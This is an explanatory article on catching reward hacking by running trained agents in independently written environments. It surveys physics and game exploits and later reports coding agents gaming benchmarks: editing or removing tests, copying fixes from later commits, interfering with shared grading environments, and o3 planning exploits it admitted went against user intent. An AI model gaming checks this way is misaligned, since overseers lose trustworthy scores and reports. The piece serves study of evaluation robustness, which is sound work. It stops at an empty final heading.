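# Cross-checking agent behaviour across independent environment implementations to expose bug exploitation

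## How a second implementation could reveal an exploit

Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually learns behaviour that earns more reward. The environment is usually software too, such as a physics simulator, a game, or a sandbox in which the agent runs commands. Software contains bugs, and an agent can score well by exploiting one. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

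One way to catch such behaviour is to run the trained agent in a second version of the environment that other people wrote separately. If the sliding depends on a mistake in one physics engine, it should stop working in an engine without the mistake, while ordinary walking should still work. The outcome can be hard to interpret, because two programs may produce different results for reasons unrelated to the exploit, or produce the same result because they share a mistake.

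### Policies, returns and environments

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) sets out the usual formal description of such a task, the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T$ that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The agent chooses actions using a policy $\pi$, which assigns a probability to each action in each state and is usually a neural network in practice.

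Running a policy produces a sequence of states, actions and rewards. The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where a $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The value of the policy, $J(\pi)$, is its average return over many runs. Training searches for policies with a higher $J$, regardless of whether the reward comes from doing the task or from a bug.

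This is why the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the agent as an optimizer over the simulator, one that may find a bug before a person does. Its list of common bugs, drawn from simulators of communication networks and drones, includes queues that do not empty between episodes, movement applied twice per step, and throughput computed from the data offered to the network instead of the data delivered. With that last bug, a policy could flood the network, deliver very little and still score well.

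### Specification and implementation

A specification sets out the intended rules for what actions do, what counts as success, and when an episode ends. An implementation is a program written to carry out those rules. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes the specification as the "what" and the implementation as the "how", and advises removing every hint of "how" from a specification that will be used to produce several different programs.

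Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026), in *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, took the rules of a Pokémon card game from web pages, built a Python program from them, and then had a coding agent translate it into a much faster program for graphics processors. Both programs implement the same rules, so if they disagree about a card, someone can look up the correct rule.

Physics is less strictly specified. Robotics teams have no rulebook for how a tin can settles against the wall of a basket, and physics engines approximate it in different ways. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* that the engine MuJoCo treats contact as slightly soft and removes an overlap between two objects over several time steps, while the engine PhysX treats contact as hard and pushes the objects apart within one step. Both are legitimate ways to implement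 contact. Even where a formal standard exists, as it does for the C language, two compilers can give different results and both be correct, because the standard leaves some constructs open (McKeeman, 1998, *Differential Testing for Software*).

(Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" more broadly, to include the choice of training environment. In their sense the sliding robot had a misspecified task. For comparing implementations the narrower sense is the useful one, since otherwise every bug becomes part of the specification.)

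### What the difference between two scores contains

Suppose that a perfectly faithful implementation would give a policy the value $J^*(\pi)$. Implementations A and B give it $J_A(\pi)$ and $J_B(\pi)$. Write $e_A(\pi) = J_A(\pi) - J^*(\pi)$ for the amount by which A misjudges the policy, and $e_B(\pi)$ likewise. Then

$$J_A(\pi) - J_B(\pi) = e_A(\pi) - e_B(\pi).$$

Nobody can observe $J^*$, so the two errors never appear separately. An implementation-dependent exploit is a policy for which $e_A$ is large and positive because of a bug or quirk in A. If B lacks the bug, $e_B$ is near zero and the score drops when the policy moves from A to B. But the same drop appears if A is right and B is wrong to the policy's disadvantage. And if A and B contain the same error, it cancels, however large it is. That is a shared flaw. (Where the specification leaves something open, there is not even a single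 $J^*$, and two blameless implementations can differ.)

Karten and colleagues give the strictest published standard for equivalence. They call two implementations behaviourally equivalent if, for any random seed and any sequence of actions, both produce identical observations, rewards and end-of-episode signals at every step. For physics, where exact equality is out of reach, they relax this to ε-equivalence, which requires every component of the per-step output to agree within a tolerance ε. Since nobody can try all action sequences, they also train a policy in each implementation and score it in both. This tests for a sim-to-sim gap, which is a difference in policy quality caused by training in one implementation instead of the other. All five of their environments passed.

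Their purpose, though, was to replace a slow program with a fast one, which is nearly the opposite of exposing exploits, because a perfect replacement reproduces the original's bugs. If A and B are behaviourally equivalent, then $J_A(\pi) = J_B(\pi)$ for every policy, including those that exploit bugs, so running the second implementation reveals no exploits. A useful second implementation would follow the specification faithfully and draw as little as possible on the first program's code.

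### When a policy works in only one implementation

Sometimes the drop in score does come from an exploit. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) reports a case in which the simulator was a neural network trained on recordings of a four-legged robot. Policies trained in several such simulators fell there in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes, while in a conventional physics simulator the same policies fell in all 80. The drop alone would not have shown that the policies were exploiting a flaw, but the diagnosis is convincing because the paper also identifies the mechanism. None of the 10,000 recorded rows contained a fall, so the network had no examples of falling to learn from, and the failed policies had moved into states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recordings than those of a reference policy.

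A policy that exploits no bug can show the same drop if it fits one simulator too closely. Engineers often tune a simulator's parameters to match measurements of a real robot, and Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) note in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that values tuned for one simulator may not carry over to another. *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026) trained policies in one simulator and tested them in another that modelled soil more accurately. Policies trained under varied task conditions succeeded more than 90% of the time. Policies trained without most of that variation succeeded less than 20% of the time, as did a simple controller that had not been trained in any simulator. That controller cannot have learned an exploit, so a low score in the second simulator is weak evidence of one.

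A behaviour may also fail in the second implementation because that implementation has the bug. Zhou and colleagues audited a PhysX-based benchmark in which robot arms put objects into containers. They found that the engine often reported a deep overlap between an object and a thin container wall when the two were not touching. The engine then ejected the object at several metres per second, and the benchmark recorded a failure. In a test with no robot, they set a can in its basket at 300 resting positions. PhysX with the benchmark's settings ejected the can from 91% of these positions, and MuJoCo from 5%. The benchmark's own scripted demonstrations failed in the same way. After a repair to the engine, one policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, against 89 before. Someone who had trained a careful policy in MuJoCo and moved it to the unrepaired benchmark could easily have mistaken its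 failures for evidence that it exploited a bug in MuJoCo.

The software-testing literature is not quite consistent about how much a disagreement proves. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) takes any difference in output to mean that at least one program contains a bug. McKeeman treats a difference as only a candidate bug, for the reason about C compilers given above. *Jas* (2026) adds that the specification itself may be at fault if it permits more than one reasonable reading. *SmartOracle* (2026) supports the more cautious view, reporting that most differences found in a typical large run of automated comparisons are not actionable bugs. For simulators, where many implementation details are left open and the output is a long chain of steps, the share of differences that don't indicate a bug is probably no smaller.

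Adding more implementations makes it easier to tell which one is at fault. As Avizienis notes, two versions can detect a disagreement but cannot settle it, whereas three or more can vote. *WFDB-x* (2026) rewrote a package for handling signal recordings in seven programming languages and compared all seven with the C original on random inputs. When only some of the seven differed from C, the fault was in the new code, but when all seven agreed with each other against C, it was in the original, which read memory it should not have and let integers overflow. *WFDB-x* also reproduced and examined every difference, since a vote alone gives the wrong answer whenever the majority shares the error.

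### When a policy works in both

Agreement between the implementations may mean that the strategy is sound, or that the policy has not yet reached the states where they differ. Karten and colleagues concede that their own test has this limitation, because a stronger policy visits situations that weaker ones never do and may uncover gaps there. Agreement is therefore evidence about the policy tested, but it does not show that the implementations will agree for the next policy.

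The more serious possibility is that both implementations share a flaw, because two teams working from the same text can make the same mistake. Avizienis calls the specification the "hard core" of the approach, since its ambiguities and omissions push independent programmers towards related faults. In *SPECA*, Kamba and Sannai (2026) audited eleven programs that implement the rules of the Ethereum blockchain. They describe a semantic blind spot, where every implementation adopts the same wrong reading of an ambiguous requirement, so the outputs match and comparing them does not reveal the error. To find such errors, they check each program directly against the written requirements.

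A wrong reward is the extreme case because it can occur without any mistake by the implementers. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent whose designers wanted it to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead. The flip is physically valid, so every correct simulator will allow it and give the same reward for it.

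Skalse and colleagues make this precise. They call two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

$\pi'$ scores higher than $\pi$ under one reward and lower under the other. Their example is a robot that cleans a house. The owner cares equally about the attic, bedroom and kitchen, but rewards only the attic. Cleaning only the attic therefore earns 1 and cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen earns 0, although the owner would value the first at 1 and the second at 2.

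The definition compares two values under the same transition function and changes only the reward. The attic-only policy earns exactly 1 in every faithful implementation of the house with the same instruction, so $e_A$ and $e_B$, in the notation used earlier, are both zero. The problem is the gap between $J^*$ and what the owner wanted, which comparing implementations does not measure.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is trivial (it values every policy equally) or both rank all policies in the same order. They say their definition may be too strict, and stress that a hackable reward is far from a guarantee that training will find the hack. Still, the result gives little reason to assume that a slightly wrong reward is harmless.

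A second implementation can reveal a mistake in the code that computes a reward. For example, the specification might ask for data delivered while one program counts data offered. A second team that writes its own scoring code from the specification may well get this right, and the two programs will then give different scores. If both teams reuse the same scoring code, the comparison will not reveal the mistake because both programs will contain it.

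### When a policy fails in both

When a policy fails in every implementation, the obvious explanation is that the policy is bad, and one line of research on driving software builds on this. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, call a failing test simulator-agnostic if the driving system also fails it in another simulator with equivalent capabilities, and simulator-dependent if the failure occurs only in some simulators. They assume that a failure in all three of their simulators indicates a true defect in the driving system. They call simulator-dependent failures invalid because the cause may be random variation between runs, poor synchronisation between programs, or a bug in a simulator.

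Zhou and colleagues distrust failures that appear in only one simulator, just as someone looking for exploits distrusts successes that appear in only one. Both approaches assume that the simulators are independent, and they may not be. The benchmark that threw cans out of baskets runs on PhysX, and so does RoboDojo, a different benchmark on a different simulation platform. Zhou and colleagues found objects flying out in RoboDojo too, in 7 of 40 episodes of one policy, all of which counted as failures. A policy that placed every object correctly could therefore fail in both benchmarks.

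### Neighbouring techniques

Several established techniques resemble this comparison, and they differ in what they vary and what they compare.

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification. A supervising program runs all the versions on the same input and looks for a consensus among their outputs, so that the system can keep working when one version fails.

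Differential testing runs existing programs on the same varied inputs, often generating millions of them, and compares the outputs. A person then reviews any difference as a possible bug. The method doesn't need an oracle, meaning a way to know the correct output in advance.

In sim-to-sim transfer, researchers run the same trained policy in different simulators and compare its returns or success rates. *UniLab* (2026), a system for training robots on two physics engines, scores each policy in both engines with the reward weights used to train it, so that a change in score reflects the engine rather than a change in reward weights.

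Domain randomization varies the parameters of a single simulator during training. In *UniLab*, these include mass, friction, gravity and motor strength. The policy has to do well across the whole range, but randomization does not by itself compare the policy's behaviour between settings. It can break a strategy that depends on one exact value of friction. However, every setting runs the same code, so a bug in that code can be present in all of them.

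## Exploits recorded in games and physics simulators

Researchers have usually found these exploits while studying something else. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) compares training algorithms on eight Atari games. Its method, an evolution strategy, makes 798 randomly altered copies of a neural network in each round, has each copy play one game, and averages the 50 best scorers into the next network. One of the resulting networks scored close to a million points in Q\*bert, a game where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) puts the previous best at around 24,000.

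### Q\*bert: arcade game, port or emulator

When Chrabaszcz and colleagues watched the trained networks play, they saw one finish the first level and then keep hopping from cube to cube, apparently at random. The cubes blinked and the score kept rising, but the game did not move to the second level as it should have. The score counter, which only goes up to 99,999, rolled over many times. The researchers wrote that they did not know why the game failed to advance.

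The exploit often failed. In 30 runs of the same network that differed only in their opening moments, 22 ended with a low score. If such a policy were moved to a second emulator, a single game would therefore fail 73% of the time even if the two emulators were identical, and ten games in a row would all fail about 4.5% of the time, since $(22/30)^{10} \approx 0.045$.

The bug could have been in the original arcade game, in the port (the version rewritten for the Atari 2600 home console), or in the emulator, which imitates that console on a modern computer. In a thread that mckafka99 (2018) opened on the AtariAge forum, one player could not reproduce the behaviour and wondered whether the emulator was the cause. A month later, another player reported doing it on a real console and pointed to a video. A third remembered running into the same bug in ordinary play, though never reliably. These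 are only forum reports, but they are specific, and they almost rule out the emulator. Nobody in the thread traced the cause in the game's code.

The arcade game probably doesn't have the bug either. Warren Davis, who worked on it, told the BBC that the behaviour looked wrong but that he was not familiar with the ported code (*AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game*). He did not think the arcade version would do the same, according to Silicon UK's *‘Evolutionary’ AI Tricks Classic Video Game Q\*bert Into Delivering Points Overdrive*. This was his expectation rather than a test result, but it makes the port the likely source of the bug.

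Whether a second implementation would have exposed the exploit depends on whether it replaced the emulator or the game. Another accurate emulator running the same port would have produced the same million points, but the arcade game would not have, if Davis is right.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe a second strategy, in which the agent jumps off the pyramid so that an enemy follows and dies. They say the agent loses a life but earns enough points from the kill to gain another. Lehman and colleagues call this a known bug and say the game does not count the jump as a lost life. The first account describes a tedious but legitimate use of the scoring rules that any faithful version of the game would allow, whereas the second describes a port that miscounts lives. The second is probably the better account, because Chrabaszcz and Hutter are among its co-authors and a player in the AtariAge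 thread independently describes dying this way without losing a life.

### Replaying speedruns on original consoles

Makers of tool-assisted speedruns routinely check for emulator bugs. A tool-assisted speedrun is a file of controller inputs, prepared in an emulator, that completes a game with more than human speed and precision. TASVideos, an online archive of these runs, allows glitches in the game itself, including those the publisher fixed in a later release, but bans techniques that work only because of a bug in the emulator. If a published run turns out to contain a known emulator bug, a slower run that avoids the bug replaces it.

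To check a run, someone plays the file back on the original machine, which the community calls console verification. In the process the TASVideos guide describes, a script first converts the file, because emulators usually store one input per frame while most consoles read the controller on a different schedule. A replay device then replaces the controller and sends the inputs. It usually stays in sync by tracking each time the console reads the controller, but where that doesn't work, it can follow the video signal or count clock cycles.

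Comparing an emulator with the original console provides a correct reference, which comparisons between physics engines lack. An emulator is meant to reproduce the console's behaviour, so any difference between the two counts as an emulator error. If a glitch works on both, the bug is in the game itself.

A failed replay is harder to interpret. In *Console De-Verified*, Alyosha started a public list of runs that worked in an emulator but failed on hardware. Most of the explanations don't involve exploits. Some games read uninitialised memory, whose contents vary between consoles and even on the same console, depending on which game was played before. In one Zelda run, the hero crossed a pit in the emulator but fell into it on the console because of such memory and a wrongly initialised save file. Two other runs failed because of small timing errors in the converted input, and correcting the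 timing fixed them.

A run of Wario Land II is the closest thing to an emulator exploit in the list. The player finishes a level by going outside its boundaries, which works in the emulator but fails on the console. The game tries to read video memory on the exact cycle when the graphics chip releases it, and the emulator gets that cycle wrong. The route may still be sound. Alyosha's workaround was to press a few irrelevant buttons so that the read would fall on another cycle.

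A trained policy can adjust to what happens on the screen, but an input file cannot, so one mistimed jump can ruin the rest of a replay. Running the policy in a second implementation is therefore a fairer test of its strategy than replaying its recorded actions. The policy may behave differently there, so the tester has to look at its behaviour as well as its score.

The list also contains two cases in which two emulators agreed but were both wrong. A second emulator treated the *Wario Land II* run much as the first did. In *Daiku no Gen-san*, two emulators matched cycle for cycle, so comparing them would not have revealed the error. The character failed to beat the level in both emulators but beat it on the console. The difference came from a rare case in how the hardware times the drawing of moving figures.

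TASVideos does not require console verification. RetroEdit, a contributor to Alyosha's thread, explains that the rule forbids exploiting emulation bugs, not merely relying on inaccurate emulation, and that a judge has to decide whether a bug is serious enough to reject a run. A research team comparing simulators has to make much the same decision, usually without anything like a console to check against.

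### Physics engines

Lehman and colleagues collected stories from researchers who evolve virtual creatures, robots and programs. Several concern the simulated creatures that Karl Sims evolved from connected blocks in the 1990s. When Sims selected for swimming speed, some creatures twitched small body parts very fast and shot through the water. The simulator used the Euler method, which in its simplest form treats velocity and force as constant during each time step $h$. For slow motion the error is small, but for rapid oscillation it adds energy from nowhere. A mass on a frictionless spring with angular frequency $\omega$ should keep the same energy forever. Under this method its energy grows by a factor of

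$$1 + h^2\omega^2$$

at every step, so doubling the frequency quadruples the surplus.

Testing the swimmers in a different engine with a better integration method would have exposed their exploit. But a second team could easily have chosen the Euler method too, since it is the simplest one in the textbooks. Both engines would then have rewarded twitching, even though they shared no code.

Sims's jumping creatures exploited a narrower bug, an error in the collision code that threw a creature into the air when two corners of its body touched in a certain way. A separately written engine would be very unlikely to contain exactly the same error.

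Nick Cheney and colleagues found a similar exploit when evolving soft robots in simulation. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Evolution produced creatures of only a few cells, whose lowest cells sank into the ground during the long steps before the simulator detected a collision. The engine then pushed those cells out again, which gave the creatures extra energy to vibrate across the floor. The team raised the minimum size, increased the damping at the ground and changed how the simulator calculated the time step. A physical version of such a robot would presumably have gone nowhere, an extreme case of what roboticists call the reality gap.

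In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, with better scores for lower stress on the aircraft and pilot. Near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Feldt found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the simulator. The evolved controllers were applying a force too large for the simulator to store, so the value overflowed to zero and was scored as a perfectly gentle landing. A second simulator that could store larger numbers would have shown that the same controllers wrecked the aircraft.

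People also noticed a problem when robots in the video game NERO wiggled up vertical walls instead of walking around them. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to a little-known bug in Torque, the game's engine. Rewriting NERO on the same engine would probably have preserved the wall-walking.

In most of these cases, someone investigated because the motion or the score was absurd. SIMUGUARD, the auditing tool in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, checks for impossible motion more systematically. It logs every physics step and flags any object that starts moving at a contact faster than gravity or the robot's touch can explain. The paper uses it to find correct placements that the simulator spoiled, but it should also flag creatures that gain speed from a collision error.

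### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained teams of hiders and seekers in an arena built on the MuJoCo physics engine. Agents could move, grab boxes and ramps, and lock them in place. After a preparation phase, hiders earned 1 point at each step when they were all out of sight and lost 1 when a seeker saw any of them. Seekers received the opposite reward. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, wrote that agents quite often exploit an environment or its physics engine in unintended ways. The exploits in this project had at least three different causes.

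One exploit came from the physics engine. Hiders learned to push ramps through the arena wall, where seekers could no longer use them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a newer collection of such stories, quotes the researchers' explanation that the hiders were abusing MuJoCo's contact physics. MuJoCo's soft contacts may have let the ramps through. An engine with harder contacts might have stopped them or thrown them across the arena.

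In box surfing, seekers learned after 380 million episodes to climb onto a box, grab it and ride it to the hiders' shelter. Baker and colleagues, who wrote the environment, attribute this to the move action, which applies a force to the agent whether or not it is touching the ground. *AI Finds A Way* calls surfing a bug in the physics simulator, but MuJoCo calculated the result of that force correctly. If a second team built the game on another engine from the instruction "agents move by applying a force to themselves", surfing would work there too. If the instruction was "agents walk", the team might require contact with the ground, which would prevent surfing.

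The remaining exploit came from the reward. Packt Hub, which reproduced OpenAI's list of surprising behaviours, reports that without an explicit penalty for leaving the play area, hiders in rare cases took a box and ran away with it endlessly. Running away was an effective way to hide. The published version of the game deducts 10 points from agents that stray too far.

### Recent cases

Newer exploits involve simulators and agents that did not exist when Lehman and colleagues made their collection. Most of the policies that fell in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* had exploited neural-network simulators that rarely predicted falls. Even when given the true history of a robot that was about to fall within 0.2 seconds, these simulators predicted the fall in at most 12% of cases. One policy fell in every episode in the physics engine without having exploited its simulator. Its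 learned simulator had also predicted a fall in every episode, by about step 17, so the policy was simply bad.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) records language models exploiting errors in the rules of text games. In a version of Wordle, the program completed guesses that were too short using letters from the secret word, and Gemini 3.1 Pro planned to use this to bypass the guessing. In a Tower of Hanoi puzzle, o3 found that the program accepted a larger disc on top of a smaller one. The models described both flaws in their written reasoning, so identifying the exploits did not depend on interpreting unusual scores.

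These exploits are about the easiest for a second implementation to expose, because the rules of both games are short and familiar, and another programmer is unlikely to make the same mistake of filling in a guess with the answer. The exploits are weak evidence about ordinary software, though, because these environments are designed to measure how models exploit flaws.

### When the task is at fault

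Unlike Q\*bert, the boat-racing game CoastRunners had no bug for the agent to exploit. *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI (2016), describes an agent that found a lagoon and circled in it, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players. The game awards points for hitting targets and not for progress around the course, and the researchers had assumed that the score would reflect whether the agent was winning the race. A faithful copy of CoastRunners, written from scratch, would reward the same circling.

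The speedrunning site TASVideos has a category for maximum scores, and its rules forbid infinite scoring loops that delay the end of the game. That rule would disqualify both the circling boat and the blinking pyramid, although the first results from a badly chosen goal and the second from a bug.

Lehman and colleagues report two cases that come close to a natural experiment on whether changing the simulator stops an exploit. Sims at first rewarded creatures for their average speed over the ground, and they evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, some adding a somersault to go further. Peter Krcah later evolved jumping creatures in a different simulator. Krcah first rewarded the greatest height of the creature's centre of gravity, and some creatures were simply tall towers that never moved. Krcah then rewarded the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, and some creatures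 scored nearly ten times better by tipping over head first so that their foot swung up into the air. The tasks were not identical, so this is not a controlled test, but changing the simulator did not stop creatures from benefiting from their height, because tall things store energy and fall over in both simulators.

One case in the collection falls between the two groups. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using their well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The search put every atom at the same point in space. After the physicists patched the model, the search found another arrangement that broke a different physical law. According to the sources, the fault was in the physicists' model, which was also the specification. A second program that implemented the same equations would therefore have accepted the same impossible arrangements,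 and only a different model could have exposed the error.

### How common are exploits?

These cases do not show how often exploits occur. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 as a "greatest hits" collection. They do not know how many experiments ran without an exploit. They also say that researchers tend to treat such episodes as a nuisance, fix the bug and leave it out of the paper, so the published cases are probably a small fraction of those noticed.

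Unnoticed exploits are a bigger problem than conspicuous ones. People notice a score of a million points in Q\*bert or a robot on a vertical wall, but a bug that raises a score by 5% looks like progress. Baker and colleagues tracked how far boxes moved during training, and the distance increased only slightly when agents discovered box surfing. They warn that judging behaviour by watching it will become intractable as environments grow.

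The choice of agent also affects which bugs testing finds. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025) describes TITAN, a testing agent that found four previously unknown bugs in an online role-playing game. One froze the game when the player used an on-screen button. An older agent missed it because it always used the inventory menu. Another bug marked a quest as complete after five kills when it required six. An agent trained to finish quests could keep exploiting this bug without anything looking wrong on screen.

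Estimating how often agents exploit bugs requires checking every run, including the unremarkable ones. *OWE-Bench* (2026) did this for coding agents and found exploit attempts in 38 of 2,912 trials.

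## Exploits recorded in coding sandboxes and agent benchmarks

The coding agents in *OWE-Bench* are language models that can run commands on a computer. A benchmark for such agents measures the share of a fixed list of tasks that they complete. In a typical coding task, the agent works in a container, an isolated software environment that holds a copy of a project and the tools to run it. The agent reads a bug report and edits the project's code. Tests then run the edited code, and a scoring program uses the results to determine whether the agent passed.

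A benchmark score is meaningful only if the agent can change the project's code but not the tests, their results or the scoring program. Many benchmarks don't ensure this, because they run the tests in the container where the agent has been working and accept the results without checking them.

In a coding sandbox or agent benchmark, the task description is the specification, and the container, tests and scoring program are the implementation. Hamin and Edelman, writing in late 2025 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, use almost the same distinction to define cheating. They say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the task works in practice, so that its score is no longer valid.

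### The Berkeley audit

In April 2026 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, led by the PhD student Hao Wang, published an audit of eight agent benchmarks. The team's program scored close to the maximum on most of them without solving any tasks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) gives six benchmarks at 100% in its headline, but five at 100% and a sixth at roughly 100% in its text. The program scored about 98% on GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop software.

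The next month, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) described BenchJack, an automated version of the audit. It uses a coding agent to read a benchmark's code, list the flaws and write a program that exploits them. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and scored nearly full marks on nine. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks are too varied for one exploit to cover. OSWorld was among the nine, so the April audit probably scored only 73% on it because the audit was incomplete, not because OSWorld was sounder.

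Wang and colleagues sort the flaws into eight classes. The last column below shows the number of benchmarks in which each class was a main cause of the exploit. Four benchmarks had two main causes, so they count twice.

| Class of flaw | What goes wrong | Benchmarks (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the scoring program share an environment, so the agent can interfere with grading | 4 |
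| Trusting untrusted output | The scoring program believes results that the agent's code can influence | 4 |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution | 2 |
| Running the agent's input | The scoring program treats text from the agent as code | 2 |
| Weak text matching | Keywords or fragments pass for a correct answer | 1 |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | Something easier than the task earns full marks | 1 |
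| Manipulating an AI judge | The agent's answer contains text that sways the language model grading it | 0 |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers the task doesn't need, such as open internet access | 0 |

Six of the ten benchmarks had one or both of the first two flaws, which come from how the designers set up the evaluation. For example, SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports, restores the original tests before grading, but the agent's submission can still alter the reported results. A second team rebuilding such a benchmark could easily make the same choice, because running the tests alongside the submitted code is the simplest arrangement. The two versions would then share the flaw, like two physics engines that both use the Euler method.

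Anyone who controls the machine can make it print any score, so a perfect score proves little by itself. Wang and colleagues therefore limit what counts as an exploit. It has to start through the benchmark's official entry point with a default or minimal agent, and it can use only the information and actions available to a model in an ordinary run. Tampering with the benchmark beforehand is not allowed. The exploits therefore rely on control that the benchmark gives every agent it tests.

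That answers the objection as far as the benchmarks' security goes, but it doesn't show that agents find these exploits by themselves. BenchJack could read the whole benchmark, including the scoring code, and was instructed to look for flaws. An agent in an ordinary run is trying to complete a task and often can't see how the scoring works. The near-100% figures are the share of tasks that someone could exploit, which is much higher than the share of published results that are wrong.

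Some published results are wrong, though. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the real fixes from later commits in each project's history. Without those answers, its score would be around 61%, or somewhat higher if it could have solved a few of them without copying.

### Agents that look for a new exploit

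Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent repair the benchmarks, and almost all of the original exploits failed on the repaired versions. But when BenchJack could search for new exploits, only four of the repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, were still highly exploitable.

A repaired benchmark is effectively a second implementation of the same tasks, so this experiment comes close to the comparison that could reveal an exploit. An exploit that does not adapt will fail in the second version, but an agent that can search again may succeed in both by different means. Sims's twitching swimmers could not search a new physics engine for another bug, whereas a language model can read an error message and try something else. Two unrelated bugs can then make $e_A$ and $e_B$ both large, and the scores will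 agree.

(BenchJack was under orders to attack. An ordinary agent whose first shortcut fails might simply do the task, and the comparison would work better.)

On the four benchmarks with sounder designs, three rounds of attack and repair brought the exploitable share below 10%, and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena, which tests web browsing. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, carried out both the attacks and the repairs, so a stronger attacker might still find exploits that it missed, even on the two benchmarks that reached zero.

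### Exploits that nobody asked for

Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's old evaluation logs with a language-model tool, and people checked every successful case it flagged. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, agents got their answers from the internet in 0.3% of logs. On SWE-bench Verified, agents passed in 0.1% of logs by looking up newer versions of the code and in 0.2% by gaming the tests. The highest rate was 4.8%, on CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, where agents have to exploit known software vulnerabilities. These rates are lower bounds because the tool can miss cases.

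CAISI reports that GPT-5 found three Cybench answers online and o3 found one. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 read newer code in two cases, and o4-mini passed five tasks by removing checks from the code or adding special cases for the tests. On CVE-Bench, Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1 and GPT-4o produced the required effect on the target server without using the intended vulnerability. Several models found the same loopholes in the same few tasks, and a later version of CVE-Bench closes some of them.

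Failed attempts were much more common. Every model tried guessing the secret string that solves a Cybench challenge, and none guessed correctly. Five models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but this had no effect because the benchmark restores the tests before grading. BenchJack later bypassed this safeguard, but CAISI found no agent that had done so.

Copied answers and wrong answers that pass the tests need different checks. A fix copied from a project's later history is correct, so any sound scoring program will accept it, including one written independently. Exposing the copying requires rerunning the agent in a sandbox where it can't reach the answer. CAISI's *Background* mentions a similar case, in which Scale AI, an evaluation company, caught models searching the web for benchmark answers. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell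 by about 15%, though some of that drop may have come from losing legitimate help. When a wrong answer passes the tests, a second set of tests or a comparison with a reference patch can reveal the error without rerunning the agent.

The evaluation organisation METR found a much wider spread of rates. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that an early version of OpenAI's o3 exploited the evaluation in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a collection of tasks. Exploits were more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and occurred in every run of one task. RE-Bench shows the agent the entire scoring function. METR thinks this may make the function easier to bypass and also prompt the model to try, although harder tasks could also explain the difference. Wang and colleagues cite METR for a rate of over 30% of runs, which is consistent with the RE-Bench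 result (43 times 0.7% is about 30%) but is not a general rate.

Misunderstanding the task doesn't explain much of this behaviour. After o3 planned one exploit, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered no every time. Instructions did not help on one task, where o3 planned an exploit in 80% of runs with the original prompt and in 95% when the prompt asked for methods the designer likely intended, according to a table in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). METR ran each prompt 20 times, so the difference is 16 runs against 19, which is too small to conclude that the request made exploitation more likely.

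METR used two methods to detect exploits, and each missed some. On RE-Bench, staff looked for suspiciously high scores and then read those runs. On HCAST, where scores cannot go above 1, a language model read the transcripts and flagged suspicious ones for people to check. When METR tried both methods on the same runs of an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both caught two exploits, the language model alone caught two more, and the score check alone caught one. A re-run in a second environment might catch cases that both miss, particularly exploits that raise a score only slightly.

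### Kernels that borrowed the answer

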